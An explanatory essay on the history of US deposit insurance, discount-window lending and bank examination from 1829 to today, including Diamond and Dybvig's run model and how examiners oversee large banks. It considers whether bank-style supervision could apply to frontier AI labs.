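# Deposit insurance in exchange for bank examination, as a model for overseeing AI labs

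## Bank runs, deposit insurance and bank examiners

Nearly every bank in the United States operates under an exchange with the federal government. The government insures the bank's deposits up to a limit and lets the bank borrow from the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank. In return, the bank accepts continuous examination. Government examiners read its confidential books, question its staff and can order it to change how it does business.

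Some AI policy researchers want similar oversight for AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Whether banking is a good guide depends largely on why banks need the government's help. They need it because of a weakness in how they fund themselves.

### Why a sound bank can fail

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time, and lends most of the money out for years as mortgages and business loans. On an ordinary day only a few customers want cash, so a small reserve is enough. If the bank needs more, it can't quickly sell its loans at full value, even if the loans are good. A buyer with only a few days to decide has no time to check thousands of mortgages, and will offer less than they would bring in over their full term.

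Suppose a bank has $100 million in assets, with $10 million in cash and $90 million in loans. It owes its depositors $95 million. The remaining $5 million is the owners' capital, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Suppose also that every borrower will repay in full, so the bank is sound, and that loans sold in a hurry fetch 80 cents on the dollar.

| | Before | After withdrawals of 30 | After withdrawals of 50 |
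|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Loans | 90 | 65 | 40 |
| Deposits still owed | 95 | 65 | 45 |
| Owners' capital | 5 | 0 | −5 |

The bank pays the first 10 of withdrawals from cash. To pay the next 20, it has to sell loans worth 25, and the loss of 5 wipes out the owners' stake. Losses on any further forced sales fall on the depositors who have not yet withdrawn. If depositors demand all 95 at once, the bank can raise only 82 (10 in cash and 72 from the loans). It pays depositors in full until the money runs out, and those still in the queue, who are owed 13, get nothing even though no borrower has missed a payment.

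A depositor who expects the others to withdraw less than 30 can safely leave her money in the bank. If she expects them to withdraw more, she should take hers out right away, even if she is certain that the loans are good. In a bank run, many depositors withdraw at once because each fears that the others will. Money and Banking's *Bank Runs and Panics* calls such a bank solvent, since its assets are worth more than its debts, but illiquid, since it cannot turn those assets into cash quickly without a large loss.

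Runs did enormous damage in the Great Depression. About 40% of American banks failed, closed or merged into others between 1929 and 1933, according to former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke's Nobel lecture, quoted in Brookings' *How does deposit insurance work?* (2023). The surviving banks became very reluctant to lend.

### The argument of Diamond and Dybvig

Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, argued that banks offer deposits despite their fragility because the feature that makes them fragile also makes them useful. People do not know when they will need their money and would like to insure against needing it early. No insurer can sell that policy because nobody else can verify the need, but a bank can provide the cover indirectly.

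Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, worked through the model with small numbers. A hundred people have $1 each. An investment doubles the money after two periods but returns only the original $1 if someone pulls out after one. Twenty-five of them will need their money early, but nobody knows at the start which ones. Someone who holds the investment directly gets $1 if they need the money early and $2 otherwise.

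Now a bank pools the hundred dollars and promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and about $1.81 to anyone who waits. It can keep both promises because paying 25 people $1.28 uses $32 of the investment, the other $68 doubles to $136, and $136 shared among 75 people is $1.81 each. The average payout falls from $1.75 to $1.68, but cautious people accept that in return for a higher payout if they have to withdraw early.

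That works as long as only the 25 withdraw early. If a fraction *f* of all depositors withdraws early, each person who waits receives 2 × (1 − 1.28*f*) / (1 − *f*) dollars. If *f* is 25%, that is $1.81, so waiting is better than withdrawing $1.28 early. At 56.25%, the two amounts are equal. Above that, even people who don't need their money early do better to withdraw it, and once 79 people have asked for $1.28, the bank owes $101.12 but has only $100. So there are two stable outcomes, one where only the people who need their money early withdraw and one where everybody does. In both, each depositor is acting sensibly given what she expects the others to do.

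Almost anything that all the depositors see at once can start a run on a bank that would otherwise have survived. Diamond's example is a newspaper story that the bank is doing badly. Many readers may know the story is wrong and still withdraw their money, because they cannot be sure what the other readers will do.

Banks can defend themselves against runs in two ways, but neither is very good. A bank could promise only $1 for early withdrawal, which rules out runs, but then its customers gain nothing over holding the investment themselves. Or it could stop paying after the 25th withdrawal, as American banks regularly did before deposit insurance. In the model, the threat of stopping is enough to prevent a run if everyone knows how many people will really need cash. When that number varies, the bank sometimes turns away people who need their money.

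It works better for the government to guarantee that every depositor will receive what the bank owes her, whatever the others do. The patient depositor then gets her $1.81 by waiting, so she and everyone like her wait, there is no run, and the government pays nothing. Diamond and Dybvig showed that in the simple version of their model, the tax behind the guarantee never has to be levied, as long as people believe the government could levy it. The government therefore rarely has to pay out on a credible guarantee because of a run alone.

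The argument also supports government insurance over private insurance. A private insurer has to hold reserves large enough to make its promise credible, whereas a government can tax. Diamond and Dybvig left a limited role for private insurers. In *Private-sector deposit insurance is reemerging. Can it work?*, Wack (2026) reported that a group of community banks plans to insure balances above the federal limit, and that sceptics think such schemes have a spotty history.

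There is a large catch, and Diamond and Dybvig pointed it out themselves. Their imaginary bank has one investment, which never fails. Real bankers choose their loans, and outsiders see little of the choice. Once the government guarantees deposits, depositors have no reason to care how risky the loans are, while the owners keep the gains from a gamble and leave part of the losses to the insurer. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. Diamond and Dybvig thought it likely that insurance would still be worth having, but that some kind of bank regulation would have to come with it, doing the job that a lender's conditions do in a loan contract. They did not model that part. Yet the guarantee is only cheap if somebody keeps the bank sound, and it takes away the depositors' reason to try. (They may never have been much good at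 it. There are a great many of them, and each has little to gain from studying a bank's accounts.)

### What the government provides

Deposit insurance is a government guarantee that depositors will be repaid, up to a limit, if their bank fails. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) runs it and covers up to $250,000 per depositor, per bank, for each category of account. According to the FDIC's *What We Do*, nobody has lost any insured money since the scheme began on January 1, 1934. Banks fund it through premiums that depend on their size and on how risky their regulators judge them to be, as Brookings explains, and Congress appropriates nothing. The fund is small relative to the deposits it insures. It held $150.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025, by the FDIC's count, and equalled 1.48% of insured deposits in the second quarter of 2026, when the FDIC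 insured 4,238 institutions (FDIC, 2026). A private insurer with such small reserves might struggle to reassure depositors in a panic, but the full credit of the United States backs the FDIC's guarantee.

When a bank fails, the FDIC usually sells its deposits and loans to another bank, and the depositors become that bank's customers. Otherwise it pays the insured depositors itself and liquidates the failed bank's remaining assets. Depositors may not recover all their money above the insurance limit. Uninsured depositors got all their money back at Washington Mutual but only half of it at IndyMac, both of which failed in 2008. About 39% of all deposits in American banks were uninsured in March 2025, so many depositors with large balances still have a reason to run.

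The discount window, the Federal Reserve's standing facility for lending to banks against collateral, lets banks raise cash without forced sales. The bank in the table could pledge some of its loans, borrow the 20 it needs, and keep the loans until the borrowers repay. It would avoid the loss of 5, and its owners would not be ruined. The bank pays interest, and the collateral protects the Federal Reserve if the bank cannot repay. Banks mostly pledge ordinary assets, and the Federal Reserve's *General Information* lists examples ranging from farm loans and mortgages to Treasury bonds. However, a bank can borrow quickly only if it has signed the agreements and pledged the collateral in advance. Banks have also been reluctant to borrow. Until 2003 the Federal Reserve discouraged them from borrowing in normal conditions, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve's Discount Window*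 describes that year's reform as partly an attempt to reduce the stigma.

In Diamond and Dybvig's model, the discount window can serve the same purpose as deposit insurance. It is less dependable when banks' loans are risky, because the central bank has to decide whom to help. If it must rescue every bank that runs short of cash, banks will take risks because they expect to be rescued. If it may refuse, doubts about its willingness to lend can start a run, and Diamond and Dybvig blamed the Federal Reserve for lending too little in the 1930s. The central bank therefore needs to know which banks are sound and merely short of cash. It has to learn this from their loan files, since depositors line up to withdraw their money from sound and unsound banks alike.

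### The agencies and their examiners

Three federal agencies read those files. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and oversees national banks. States charter the rest. The Federal Reserve oversees the state banks that join the Federal Reserve System, along with the holding companies that own banks. The FDIC directly oversees the state banks that don't join, more than 2,700 institutions. It also insures nearly all banks and deals with them when they fail. The state or the OCC, whichever chartered the bank, generally decides whether to close it.

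The banking agencies' main tool is examination, in which government examiners inspect a bank's records, assets, staff and controls, on its premises or remotely. Examination is part of supervision, which combines broad access to a firm's private information with discretion over how to act on it. This discretion distinguishes supervision from checking compliance with a rulebook. The law professor Lev Menand explains in *Why Supervise Banks?* (2021) that the agencies can read any books and records, take sworn testimony and issue subpoenas. They can act against a bank that has broken no explicit rule if in their opinion its practices are "unsafe or unsound", a phrase that Congress left them to define. They can also halt dividends, levy fines and remove executives.

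Regulators can also take the benefits away. The FDIC can terminate a bank's deposit insurance, and the Federal Reserve can refuse it loans without giving a reason. "Exchange" is a fair word for the present arrangement because a bank that resisted its examiners could lose these benefits.

"Exchange" is a less accurate word for how bank examination began. One school of banking scholars treats examiners as agents of the insurance fund and of the Federal Reserve's regional banks. They reason that the FDIC is in effect the largest creditor of almost every bank, and that any private creditor with so much at stake would insist on seeing the books. Menand objects that the inspectors came first. Congress set up the OCC during the Civil War, the Federal Reserve in 1913 and the FDIC in 1933, so the federal government supervised banks for decades before it lent to them through a discount window or insured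 their depositors. Menand argues that banks submit to supervision because they create most of the country's money, a public power that the government has delegated to them on conditions. The dates support Menand, but they don't show how much of banks' cooperation today is due to the insurance, which matters a lot to anyone who hopes to copy the arrangement in another industry.

### Why the comparison reaches AI labs

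A depositor can see her bank's branch, its advertising and a published summary of its accounts, but she cannot see the loan book, where the risk is. Similarly, people outside an AI lab can test the models it has released, but the lab may already be using a more capable one to write its code or run its research. A lab's use of its own AI models inside the company, including models it has not released, is usually called internal deployment. A rule that applies only when a product goes on sale does not cover internal deployment.

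This is the main reason bank examination attracts people who work on AI policy. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills takes the definition of supervision from banking and argues that supervisors with the same kind of access could learn of non-public deployments and unannounced jumps in capability, and watch how a lab uses its own tools.

AI labs are like banks in that outsiders can't easily see inside them, but the parallel is much weaker for deposit insurance. Nobody has a deposit in an AI lab, so there is no run for a government guarantee to stop. Wills's scheme therefore starts with a ban on training models above some threshold of computing power, which would apply to any lab that didn't submit to supervision. A supervised lab would receive permission to operate, roughly as a bank does from its charter, but nothing resembling insurance.

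## How examination and deposit insurance were joined, 1829 to 1935

Federal examiners inspected American banks for seventy years before the federal government insured deposits. Before and during those years, several states insured bank customers, some with careful examination and some with hardly any. Congress joined federal examination and insurance between 1933 and 1935, during the worst banking collapse in the country's history and against the wishes of the president who signed the law.

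### The national banks

In 1862 about 1,500 banks with state charters supplied most of the country's money. Nearly half of that money was bank notes, paper promises to pay gold or silver coin to anyone who presented them. The system broke down during the Civil War. In December 1861, after a rumor that Britain might join the war, banks in nearly every state stopped paying out coin, and the government soon began printing its own money. Menand recounts that Abraham Lincoln's administration feared what would happen if both it and the state banks kept printing. Reviving the old central bank was politically impossible, so Congress copied New York, which since 1838 had let anybody with enough capital open a bank.

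Under the National Bank Acts of 1863 and 1864, investors could get a federal charter for a bank, buy United States bonds and deposit them with the Comptroller of the Currency, the head of the new OCC. The bank then received notes from the comptroller worth 90% of the bonds' value, which it could lend out as money while still collecting interest on the bonds. In return, the bank kept a reserve of 15% to 25% of what it owed, published its accounts every quarter and opened its books to federal examiners, who could question its staff under oath as often as the comptroller saw fit. In 1865 Congress also made it expensive to remain a state bank by putting a 10% tax on state bank notes, and by 1868 fewer than 250 state banks remained.

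National banks had examiners but no deposit insurance. The government did guarantee their notes, though, which complicates the claim that examination came first. According to FDIC (1984), the Treasury undertook to pay the notes of a failed national bank immediately and in full, even if the bonds backing them had lost value. This made noteholders about as safe as insured depositors are today. The guarantee did not cover deposits, which soon mattered more than notes. Deposits were worth about twice as much as national bank notes by 1870 and seven times as much by the end of the century.

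Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2025), in *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, found that by the 1870s few examination reports dealt specifically with the notes the Treasury had guaranteed. Examiners wrote about the competence of the cashier, the condition of the loans and bookkeeping, and the burglar-proof doors on the safe. Hiland Hulburd, the comptroller in 1869, argued that a bank's ability to redeem its notes depended on its reserves and loans, so the government could not protect the notes without restraining the lending. Some bankers thought this supervision had no basis in law, and a New York financial magazine complained that nobody had ever created the office of bank examiner.

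These examiners could learn a lot about a bank but had little power to make it change. For many offenses, the comptroller's only formal penalty was to sue to revoke the bank's charter, which would have hurt innocent depositors and shareholders, so in practice he relied on threats. One longtime official estimated that about three quarters of examiners' reports showed some violation of law, and Menand notes that comptrollers used the violations as leverage. Lawrence Murray, who became comptroller after the Panic of 1907, told Congress that he wanted to stop being "a common scold" and have some power to act.

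Congress had not expected examiners to supervise banks alone. If a national bank failed, its shareholders could lose their investment and then have to pay in as much again. This "double liability" gave them a strong reason to watch the managers, and the bank's published accounts helped them do it. The economic historian Eugene White, whose work Menand discusses, argues that until 1913 federal supervision mainly reinforced this kind of private discipline. Comptroller John Jay Knox made a similar argument to Congress in 1881. He said that directors had to watch the staff, and the examiner had to watch the directors, because an examiner who spent a day or two in a bank could not unravel months of forged entries.

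Sometimes nobody supervised the examiner. Charles Callender, who examined banks in New York City, had a reputation for keeping banks open when they were close to failure. After three of them failed in 1871, the public learned that he had also been extorting money from the banks he examined. The comptroller let the New York Clearinghouse, an association of the city's banks, nominate Callender's successor. Conti-Brown and Vanatta report that private control over such appointments lasted well into the twentieth century.

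Examination also did nothing to stop a run once it had started. When panic broke out in 1873, the comptroller had no money to lend, and the Clearinghouse banks pooled their reserves and did the lending themselves. They refused to pool reserves in later panics, and the panics of 1893 and 1907 spread across the country. A depositor in 1893 could not read the examiner's report on her bank, and even after reading a good report she would not have known whether other depositors were about to withdraw their money.

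### Insurance run by the states

New York had tried insurance more than thirty years before the first national bank opened. Joshua Forman, a Syracuse businessman, took the idea from the Hong merchants of Canton, who held special charters to trade with foreigners and were liable for one another's debts. New York's banks shared the privilege of issuing paper money, and Forman thought they should be jointly liable for that money.

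Governor Martin Van Buren took up the plan in 1829, when most of the state's bank charters were about to expire and the banks were in a poor position to refuse. Some legislators wanted shareholders to have unlimited liability for their own bank's debts, which bankers disliked even more than the plan. Wall Street's banks still fought Van Buren's bill, and even pretended to wind up their business.

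New York's Safety Fund Act of 1829 combined deposit insurance with bank examination. It required each new or rechartered bank to pay half a percent of its capital a year into a state fund until it had paid 3%. The fund covered all the debts of a failed member, deposits as well as notes, with no upper limit. Three commissioners, one chosen by the governor and two by the banks, visited every bank three times a year and could question anybody under oath. If they found a bank insolvent or in breach of the law, they could ask a court to shut it down.

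New York's Safety Fund ran short of money within about fourteen years. Eleven member banks failed in a three-year period, and by 1842 their debts threatened to exhaust the fund. The state had to sell bonds to pay the claims, and repaid the bonds from the surviving banks' later contributions. The legislature then stopped insuring deposits and covered only notes.

Next, New York dropped the regular examinations. The governor had appointed all the commissioners since 1837, and Millard Fillmore, a state comptroller who later became president, complained that the job had become a political prize. One legislator said the commissioners were like dogs guarding a meat market and "as easily subsidized by suitable food". In 1843 the state gave their work to its comptroller, who inspected a bank only when it was suspected of being insolvent or of having filed false accounts. The insurance continued for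 another 23 years.

New York also examined banks it did not insure. After 1838 anyone could open a "free bank", which backed its notes with bonds and mortgages deposited with the state and did not join the Safety Fund. From 1840 the commissioners inspected these banks too.

Indiana's law of 1834 made all the member banks guarantee the debts of any member that failed, without setting up a fund. The members were called branches of the State Bank of Indiana, but each had its own officers and shareholders and kept its own profits. Ohio combined a mutual guarantee with a fund. The sound banks paid a failed bank's noteholders at once, and the fund then repaid the sound banks.

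| Scheme | Who examined | Who paid | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1829–1866 | Commissioners, three times a year until 1843; afterwards state officials, on suspicion only | Member banks, up to 3% of capital | Members left for other charters; $13,000 remained in the fund |
| Michigan, 1836–1842 | Commissioners, three times a year until 1840 | Member banks, at New York's rates | Collapsed about $1.2 million short |
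| Indiana, 1834–1866 | A board of bank representatives and legislative appointees, twice a year | The other members, when needed | No member ever failed; members left for national charters |
| Ohio, 1845–1866 | A board chosen by the banks, about once a year | Member banks, 10% of their notes before opening, plus special levies | Four failures; the fund returned $845,000 to the banks |

Michigan copied New York's law closely, but its banks began to fail before the fund had built up. The fund took in about $3,000, all of which went to expenses.

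The FDIC credits Indiana's record mainly to the quality of its supervision. The board could restrict a member bank's lending, regulate its dividends, or close it for mismanagement with no appeal to the courts. Most people on the board represented banks that would have to pay if the board was too lenient. The economist Warren Weber compared the insurance funds with the mutual guarantees, and in the Minneapolis Fed's *An Antebellum Lesson* he calls the period "a very clear illustration" of moral hazard and the monitoring of risk.

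Examination was not the only difference between the Ohio and New York schemes. Ohio's fund averaged 11.5% of the notes it insured, against 1% of insured debts in New York, so it could absorb far larger losses however good the examiners were. Ohio also never insured deposits. Iowa, which adopted much the same scheme in 1858, had no failures either, but its banks operated in easier times. December 1861 was hard for banks everywhere, though, and Indiana and Ohio were two of only three states whose banks kept paying out coin.

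None of this protected the state schemes from competition. Free banks drew members away, and after the federal tax of 1865 many of the remaining members took national charters.

Eight states tried again between 1907 and 1917, this time insuring deposits. Seven of them were in mainly agricultural areas west of the Mississippi. State officials examined the banks, as they did state banks generally, and the banks funded the insurance through assessments. The FDIC points out that no state explicitly guaranteed the deposits, although people called these schemes guaranties. Depositors could rely only on what the fund had collected from the banks.

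Oklahoma's fund was the first in the series. Oklahoma and Nebraska required their state banks to join, while Kansas let each bank decide. A voluntary fund is likely to attract weak banks, because joining lets them advertise that their deposits are safe, while a strong bank that joins mostly pays for its rivals' failures. Depositors in Kansas also had to wait for their money. When a bank failed, they received interest-bearing certificates, then a share of the proceeds as the bank's assets were sold, and the balance from the fund only at the end. A depositor who needed cash within a week would still have a good reason to withdraw it at the first sign of trouble.

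Then farm banks began to fail in large numbers. Conti-Brown and Vanatta count 52 bank failures a month across the country in 1925, four fifths of them in towns of fewer than 2,500 people. A fund that collects only from the banks of one farming state is likely to run short when low crop prices ruin many of them at once. Oklahoma's scheme ended in 1923, Kansas's in 1929 and Nebraska's in 1930. Diamond and Dybvig's argument for a guarantor that can levy taxes applies fairly strongly here, because these funds could raise more money only from the same struggling banks.

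### Federal Reserve loans, for members

Congress gave banks a source of emergency cash twenty years before it created federal deposit insurance. The Federal Reserve Act of 1913 set up twelve regional Reserve Banks that could lend to member banks against good collateral. National banks had to join, and state banks could join if they kept the required reserves and accepted federal examination.

The Reserve Banks examined borrowers much as a private lender would. In 1918 the Federal Reserve Board said the main object of its examinations was to get "more detailed information as to credits". The Reserve Banks pressed members to keep proper files on the people they lent to, and the Atlanta and San Francisco Banks designed special forms for citrus growers.

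State banks that joined the Federal Reserve could borrow from it in exchange for accepting its oversight, but many declined. State charters came with lighter supervision, and competition for banks discouraged regulators from being strict. The comptroller and the state supervisors each tried to attract strong banks and push weak ones into the other's system. Most of the banks that failed in the 1920s had not joined the Federal Reserve, so they could not borrow from it as members.

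Nonmembers could borrow regularly from the Federal Reserve only from 1980, when Congress gave them the same terms as members. It also required nearly all institutions that take deposits, including savings institutions and credit unions, to hold reserves under Federal Reserve rules. They did not have to accept the Federal Reserve's own examiners in return.

### How the two came together in 1933

Supervisors knew in the early 1930s that many banks were in terrible condition. According to Conti-Brown and Vanatta, supervisors were unwilling to take the blame for closing these banks, so they left them open and hoped that confidence would return. It did not, and in March 1933, within days of taking office, Franklin Roosevelt declared a bank holiday that closed every bank in the country.

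Officials from the OCC and the Federal Reserve, until then rivals, then met day and night to pool what their examiners knew and decide which banks could reopen. They sorted the banks into those fit to open, those that needed help first, and those that should stay shut. On March 12, Roosevelt told the country by radio that banks would reopen as the government found them sound. Conti-Brown and Vanatta argue that he effectively guaranteed the reopened banks, because he had staked his new administration on the examiners' lists. If they are right, the examiners' judgment supported a federal guarantee of deposits before any law provided for one.

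Roosevelt actively opposed writing that guarantee into law, according to *More Lives than a Cat* (Gates, 2017), a history of American deposit insurance, which calls it a common misperception that the measure was part of his New Deal program. He thought insurance would encourage banks to be reckless, and his Treasury secretary, William Woodin, also opposed it (Financial History, 2024). Many bankers objected that well-run banks would pay for badly run ones, much as they just had in Oklahoma and Nebraska.

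Congress had turned down scores of deposit insurance plans over the previous four decades, according to the Cato Institute, which argues that it would also have rejected Representative Henry Steagall's if insurance had not promised to get bank credit moving again. Financial History attributes the plan's success to Vice President John Nance Garner, a cautious banker from Texas, which had run one of the eight state schemes. Both explanations could be true. An influential supporter might get a bill a hearing, but it would still have needed votes from a Congress that had repeatedly rejected such plans.

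Other ideas in circulation were also worse for the bankers. Rexford Tugwell, an adviser to Roosevelt, thought the government would make a better banker than private business. A group of economists at the University of Chicago wanted to stop banks from creating money at all. Menand treats the resulting legislation as a compromise with people who held such views, in which private banks kept the power to create money and accepted stricter supervision.

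The Banking Act of 1933 created the FDIC and insured deposits up to $2,500. It separated ordinary banking from dealing in securities, and it let the Federal Reserve remove a member bank's officers and directors if they persisted in "unsafe or unsound practices", a power that comptrollers had been requesting since at least 1892. Congress also began to end double liability for the shareholders of national banks, moving responsibility for a failed bank's losses from them to the insurance fund.

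The Banking Act of 1935 made deposit insurance permanent and set out how the FDIC could protect itself. Coverage was conditional, and the FDIC could withdraw it from a bank that continued unsafe or unsound practices. Senator Carter Glass, who played a leading part in writing both laws, explained that the FDIC could "dismiss" such banks "from the privileges of the Corporation".

The original plan would also have required every insured bank to join the Federal Reserve eventually. Congress dropped that requirement, so the FDIC became the federal examiner of the state banks outside the System. This was the largest practical change in who faced federal examiners. National banks and other Federal Reserve members already had them, but thousands of state banks did not. Because insurance was due to start on January 1, 1934, the FDIC had to examine those banks in the last months of 1933 before it could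 insure them.

A bank had to be solvent to qualify for deposit insurance, and in 1933 its solvency depended heavily on how an examiner valued its loans and bonds. A great many banks were insolvent if those assets were valued at that year's market prices. Conti-Brown and Vanatta show that supervisors in this period stopped using market prices to measure a bank's health and turned to the "intrinsic value" of its assets, which was largely a matter of the examiner's judgment. Meanwhile, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lending agency, helped weak banks qualify by buying shares in thousands of them to rebuild their capital.

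### Whether "bargain" is the right word

"Bargain" is a fairly good description of what happened in 1933 for state banks outside the Federal Reserve. They had always avoided federal examination until then, and they accepted it when they accepted deposit insurance.

Some scholars explain bank supervision in general by treating examiners as agents of the insurance fund and the Reserve Banks, and the law gives them some support. The Federal Reserve Act directed that examinations should inform each Reserve Bank about the condition of its members, and Congress justified the FDIC's powers as protection for its fund. But a banking textbook by Richard Carnell, Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller, which Menand cites as the leading statement of this view, says only that insurance gave supervision "a new rationale". That claim is weaker than saying insurance explains supervision, and much easier to defend.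 Anyone making the stronger claim would have to explain away the early national bank examiners and New York's commissioners, who had inspected free banks that no fund insured.

Lenders do not always insist on examination, either. Menand notes that the Federal Home Loan Banks, which lend to banks to support housing, have no supervisory powers, even though they take more risk in their lending than the Reserve Banks do.

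If examination is what a firm accepts in exchange for insurance, a government needs to have something at stake to justify examining a firm, and it should examine more closely where it stands to lose more. A firm that receives no guarantee or loans could reasonably ask what it gets in return for being examined.

Menand's own account, which rests on the banks' delegated power to create money, does not require a guarantee. Banks use that power whenever they lend, because they credit the borrower's account with a deposit that the borrower can spend. Officials described banking as a public power for a century. Van Buren told New York's legislature in 1829 that the state's chief duty was to see that people who accepted bank paper could "rest contented as to its value". Senator John Sherman, defending the national bank bill in 1863, compared the power to issue notes without paying out coin to the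 power to mint money. Roosevelt planned to tell the American Bankers Association in 1934 that bankers were "agents of government itself". (He left the line out when he gave the speech, which suggests that it was not a safe thing to say to bankers, whatever he believed.)

Conti-Brown and Vanatta think this credits legislators with too much foresight and the system with too much stability. They accept that protecting the currency was a dominant purpose in 1863, but say it faded almost at once, as examiners turned from notes to the general soundness of banks. Menand has a fair reply to part of this. Deposits are money too, and New York's commissioners already counted them as currency in 1831, so an examiner checking the loans behind a bank's deposits was still protecting the money supply.

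State banks fit Menand's argument less well, because they created deposit money for decades without federal examiners, and the Federal Reserve Act covered only those that chose to join. Menand sees this as a gap that Congress kept trying to close. That may well be right about what Congress wanted, but it took deposit insurance to bring most of these banks under federal examination.

In Menand's view, banks' delegated power to create money is enough to justify examining them. Deposit insurance and Federal Reserve loans make that money reliable and are not payments for good behavior. On this account, the government would not need to offer a further benefit in exchange for examination, but it would need to have delegated a power. AI labs do not create the country's money, so anyone applying the argument to them has to name another public power that they exercise on the government's behalf.

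Conti-Brown and Vanatta justify bank supervision by pointing to who bears the losses. Bankers manage the everyday risks of banking, they argue, while the public bears whatever risk remains when bankers fail. Supervision is how the two sides keep negotiating the division of risk. They call this a "corporatist bargain", a standing arrangement between government and an industry to share power, and they doubt that anyone ever settled its terms permanently. Nineteenth-century comptrollers insisted that bank failures were the directors' responsibility, but the public blamed the comptrollers after each scandal and panic. Deposit insurance then gave the government a formal share of losses for which voters already held it responsible.

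This account fits the middle of the period better than the others do, particularly the decades when examiners were blamed for bank failures but had no money to prevent them. But Conti-Brown and Vanatta acknowledge that supervisors before 1913 had no plausible financial means of bearing the leftover risk, so for half a century the public's "share" was mostly political embarrassment. If embarrassment counts as well as money, the account can explain the supervision of almost any industry that people care about, which makes it rather hard to disprove.

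By this reasoning, a government would be entitled to examine a firm whenever the public will have to deal with the consequences of its failure, even if nobody has promised to pay for them and the firm receives no formal benefit. The hard part would be showing in advance that the public is exposed.

All three accounts are mainly about whether the government is justified in examining banks, but the history is more informative about when banks accept examination. New York's banks accepted commissioners in 1829 because their charters were running out. State banks took national charters in the 1860s because a tax had left almost no profit in issuing their own notes. By the early 1880s issuing national bank notes was no longer profitable either, and a banker who wanted only deposits could take a state charter and be examined less strictly. State banks were free to refuse the Federal Reserve's loans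 along with its examiners, and most did. A justification for examining banks had been available throughout, but in 1933 banks had a new reason to accept examination, because depositors had just watched thousands of banks fail and a bank without insurance would have had to explain to them why it was still safe.

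## How examiners oversee a large bank

In Comptroller Knox's time, an examiner spent a day or two in a bank. At the largest American banks, examiners now work year-round. Small banks still get an examination similar to those of Knox's time, a full review about once a year that assesses the bank as of a single date. *Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) reports that there are more than 7,000 bank examiners across the country.

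The Federal Reserve most closely supervises eight banking groups, among them JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs. According to its *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2026), they held $16.7 trillion in assets at the end of 2025, over five times as much as the 3,316 community banking organizations the Fed also supervises.

If one of the eight consists of a parent holding company and a main bank with a national charter, the Federal Reserve examines the parent and the OCC examines the bank. Federal Reserve staff are supposed to rely on the OCC's examination reports as far as they can, but each agency forms its own judgment and gives its own rating.

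### The team

The most detailed public account of these teams is about a decade old. For *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (2015), Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, who worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, interviewed supervisors there in 2014 and used its internal staffing records. The paper aims to describe supervision without judging whether it works.

In 2014, each of the largest firms in New York had a team of 9 to 21 examiners, with an average of 13. About nine specialists in particular risks, such as bad loans or a shortage of cash, typically worked with each team. A senior officer led the team and dealt with the firm's chief executive and directors. Financial analysts on the team followed earnings, capital and liquidity, and met the chief financial officer. Other members each covered a line of business, or functions such as governance and pay. Members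 moved to a different firm's team after at most five years, partly to keep them from adopting the outlook of the firm they examined.

These teams used to have their own locked offices inside the bank. Over the previous ten years they had spent about 90% of their hours there, but by 2014 they spent about 55%. By then, examiners could read the bank's internal systems remotely, and their managers wanted them to talk to one another more and be more independent of the bank.

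Each of the eight largest banking groups still has a dedicated supervisory team, according to the *LISCC Program Operating Manual* (2025), the Federal Reserve's internal handbook for supervising them. The team shares the work with five specialist programs, staffed from across the Federal Reserve System, that cover capital, liquidity, governance and controls, planning for failure, and monitoring. Outsiders could not read the handbook until December 2025, when the Federal Reserve (2025) began publishing its manuals for large banks. The published versions are redacted, and staff are already rewriting them to fit newer policies, so some of the details below may soon change.

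### What examiners may demand

Federal law (12 U.S.C. 481) lets examiners make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" at a national bank and question its officers and agents under oath. The FDIC has similar powers under 12 U.S.C. 1820, and the Federal Reserve examines holding companies under 12 U.S.C. 1844. If a bank or a witness won't cooperate, the agencies can issue subpoenas under 12 U.S.C. 1818(n) and ask a court to enforce them.

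Federal law also requires the agencies to carry out a full, on-site examination of every insured bank at least once every 12 months (12 U.S.C. 1820(d)). A 2018 amendment lets them wait 18 months if the bank has less than $3 billion in assets, good ratings and plenty of capital. A large bank never qualifies for the longer interval, and in practice its examiners spread the required work over the year.

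Examiners mostly work from the bank's own records, so they depend on the bank keeping those records honestly. Under 18 U.S.C. 1005, anyone who makes a false entry in a bank's books to deceive an examiner faces up to 30 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Corruptly obstructing an examination is a separate crime under 18 U.S.C. 1517, punishable by up to five years in prison. These penalties apply to individuals, which probably matters to a middle manager whose boss wants a number changed.

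### A supervisory year

At the start of the year, the team writes a plan that lists the main risks at the bank and proposes what to examine. A committee of senior officials from across the Federal Reserve approves the plan and reviews it partway through the year. According to Eisenbach and colleagues, the team does not show the plan to the bank.

The team spends most of its time on what examiners call continuous monitoring. The bank sends them daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports on its businesses, risks and internal controls. Examiners may ask for any report the bank produces, and they are particularly interested in those that go to directors and senior managers, because these show what the people in charge knew when they made a decision. Examiners receive far too much material to read closely, so they look for changes from the last report and ask about them.

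Examiners question bank staff in meetings, some with a set agenda and some without. A typical question is "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" They often ask several people the same question, since conflicting answers may point to a problem.

If something looks wrong, the team can investigate without opening a formal examination. It might request extra data, hold more meetings, or test a few transactions. Examiners often prefer this because a formal examination takes longer to set up. In 2014 the New York Fed devoted the equivalent of 189 full-time staff to its largest firms. Of these, 25 worked on formal examinations of individual firms, 21 on the less formal inquiries, and 30 on reviews covering several firms. The other 113 did routine monitoring and everything else, including some work that was not supervision.

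A formal examination follows a set timetable. Suppose a team plans to spend September 1 to 30 examining how a bank forecasts withdrawals in a crisis. Under the 2025 manual, the examiner in charge must have the scope reviewed internally by July 13, 50 days before the start. By July 26, the bank receives a letter naming the examiners and listing the documents they want. During September, the examiners interview staff, read the files and test samples. Each examiner drafts conclusions by October 7, and the examiner in charge combines them by October 21. Colleagues then challenge the proposed findings, and the team records any remaining disagreement. The final letter has to reach the bank's directors and senior managers by about November 29.

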